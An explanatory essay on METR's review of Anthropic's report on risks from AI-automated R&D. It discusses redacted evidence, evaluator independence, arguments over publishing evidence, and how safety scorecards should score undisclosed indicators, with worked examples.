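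Anthropic had already acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

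METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also finds that the public report understated the acceleration overall, so readers who had only that report would have thought the models were further from the threshold than they were.

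### What a reader can check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to say when material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR used that right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kinds of evidence are missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but they cannot check the evidence itself.

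Some redactions are less damaging. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what had been removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and explained that none of it had affected the conclusions. Readers could still follow how the evidence supported those conclusions.

Outsiders can learn something from published figures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is only fourfold. Doubling researchers' output also may not double the pace of model improvement, because experiments still have to wait for computing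 power.

The public evidence is enough to make some acceleration likely. Readers have to trust METR on whether the acceleration is about twofold, how much of it is due to AI, and whether anything will slow it down. Whether it will slow matters most for forecasts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. It may be, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Conclusions from such evidence depend heavily on the assessor's judgement, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the evidence.

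METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

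There are also reasons to doubt METR's independence. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the models and acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that hopes of future access or a job can make an evaluator more lenient, and that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard does not prevent this.

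Such pressure could push this result in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and news of rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators. The finding that the August report understated the acceleration is easier to believe, because a company is unlikely to want its assessor to publish that.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the missing check should not count for or against Anthropic.

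### Publishing the evidence or keeping it secret

In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She argued that publication would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which competitors find hard to share privately, and would bring in outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from fast progress than company staff do. It would also let people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a lenient evaluator and outsiders will struggle to notice.

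Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but she thinks a careful reader should still be able to form an independent view. She thinks METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close to meeting this standard, even though METR kept its prompts and code private. By this standard, the Anthropic assessment falls well short on the evidence that mattered most.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said the details redacted in the METR assessment could accelerate other AI developers. This argument has merit, because if rapid progress is the danger, publicly explaining how Anthropic achieved it could make the danger worse. But a company that cared only about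 staying ahead would redact the same details, so outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motive from its stated reason.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions and request the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

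As Byrne's reply shows, commercial sensitivity is a reason for Anthropic not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't explain why a committee can't read it in confidence. If one did, the public would still have to trust somebody, and the committee would need specialists to interpret the material, but the judgement would no longer rest with one assessor the company had invited. In the US, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

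Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. METR's staff had more access than outsiders normally get, but everyone else received only a well-informed opinion and part of the case for it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions.

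In September more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would help reveal an evaluator who is careless or too friendly to the company. It would help less with gaps in the data if the company gave every evaluator the same selected files.

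Companies could also publish coarser numbers instead of withholding them entirely. Suppose Anthropic disclosed only that its rate of algorithmic progress had risen by between 50% and 150%. Readers could check whether that fits METR's conclusion, and competitors would learn little about how to reproduce the gain. This wouldn't work for every redaction, because sometimes a company needs to hide even the fact that a line of research paid off.

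### Scorecards built from public information

Most developers have not had an assessment like METR's, so outsiders must compare them mainly by what they publish. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index does this with 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover training data, computing power, how people use a model after release and other topics. A developer gets one point for each item it discloses adequately and none for an item it leaves blank. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

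Giving zero for a blank is the right choice in that index because it measures disclosure. It would be a mistake to read the result as a safety rating, since a company could earn a high score by describing poor safety tests in great detail.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to rate companies' safety. A panel of independent specialists studies public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, then gives each company letter grades in six areas. The best of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition got a C+ overall. Missing information is ambiguous, because a company that publishes nothing about how it monitors its own models may have no monitoring, or it may have a good system that it doesn't want attackers to study. Reviewers may also differ in how much they lower a grade for missing information, because they grade whole areas by judgement.

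### How to score a blank

Suppose a scorecard has 20 indicators of good safety practice. A company discloses enough to judge 12 of them and passes 10. If the eight undisclosed indicators count as failures, the company scores 10/20, or 50%. If the scorecard drops them, the company scores 10/12, or 83%. If they count as passes, it scores 18/20, or 90%.

The choice can also decide who wins. The table compares this company, C, with three others.

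| Company | Disclosed | Passed | Blanks count as failures | Blanks dropped | Blanks count as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| B | 16 | 12 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| C | 12 | 10 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| D | 18 | 9 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

If blanks count as failures, the companies rank A, B, C, D. Under either of the other rules, they rank C, B, A, D, so A, the most open company, falls from first to third even though no one has learned anything new about its safety.

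The alternative is to report the whole range. With N indicators, of which a company discloses d and passes k, its true score lies between

k / N and (k + N − d) / N

Company C's score could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The width of that range equals the share of indicators left blank, here 40%. Unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't narrow as the scorecard gets longer if the same share is left blank. A company that discloses 120 of 200 indicators also has a range 40 percentage points wide.

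Ranges still allow some comparisons. D can't score above 55%, so it is certainly worse than A and B on these indicators. It could beat C only if all eight of C's blanks were failures and both of D's were passes. Nobody can say how A, B and C compare with one another, so any scorecard that ranks them depends on an assumption about the blanks.

An evaluator can narrow a range by making an explicit assumption. Companies have a motive to hide failures, so the evaluator might assume that C passes its undisclosed indicators no more often than its disclosed ones. This lowers C's upper limit from 90% to 83%. But this assumption may be wrong when the withheld information is commercially valuable. Anthropic says it redacted METR's assessment to protect details that could help competitors, and those details are likely to concern methods that work.

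### Whether penalising silence works

Defenders of counting blanks as failures can argue that it gives companies a reason to disclose results. Suppose company C's eight blanks all hide failures. If the scorecard drops blanks, C scores 83% by withholding those results and 50% by disclosing them, which rewards concealment. If blanks count as failures, C scores 50% either way. Under this rule, if the blanks hide passes, disclosure raises C's score from 50% to 90%.

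So the penalty encourages companies to disclose good results but not bad ones, which could still bring bad publicity. It also punishes a company that does everything well but keeps some of it secret for a sound security reason.

The Stanford index partly tests the defence. Its average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is good evidence that scoring developers and asking them directly can get them to disclose more. It is weaker evidence about companies that prefer not to disclose, because only 14 of the 19 developers contacted took part, and the other five were left out of the average.

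By December 2025 the average had fallen back to 40. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't prove that any given company became more secretive. But every edition penalized blanks by scoring them zero, and the average still fell.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings and took binding action in only one of those cases.

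These figures are also incomplete, because a company may have fixed a fault without announcing the fix, or announced it without crediting the evaluator. Companies documented an adequate response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, but the true share could be as high as 100% if every other finding led to a private fix. The study shows that publicity alone rarely gets companies to document what they did, but not that they ignore most outside findings. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in sectors such as drugs and transport.

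Until such procedures exist, a scorecard could grade disclosure separately from safety practice, which would reward openness without guessing at the missing answers. Company C would get 60% for disclosure and a range of 50% to 90% for safety practice. A buyer who needs at least 70% for safety practice would know to ask C for the eight missing answers before signing.
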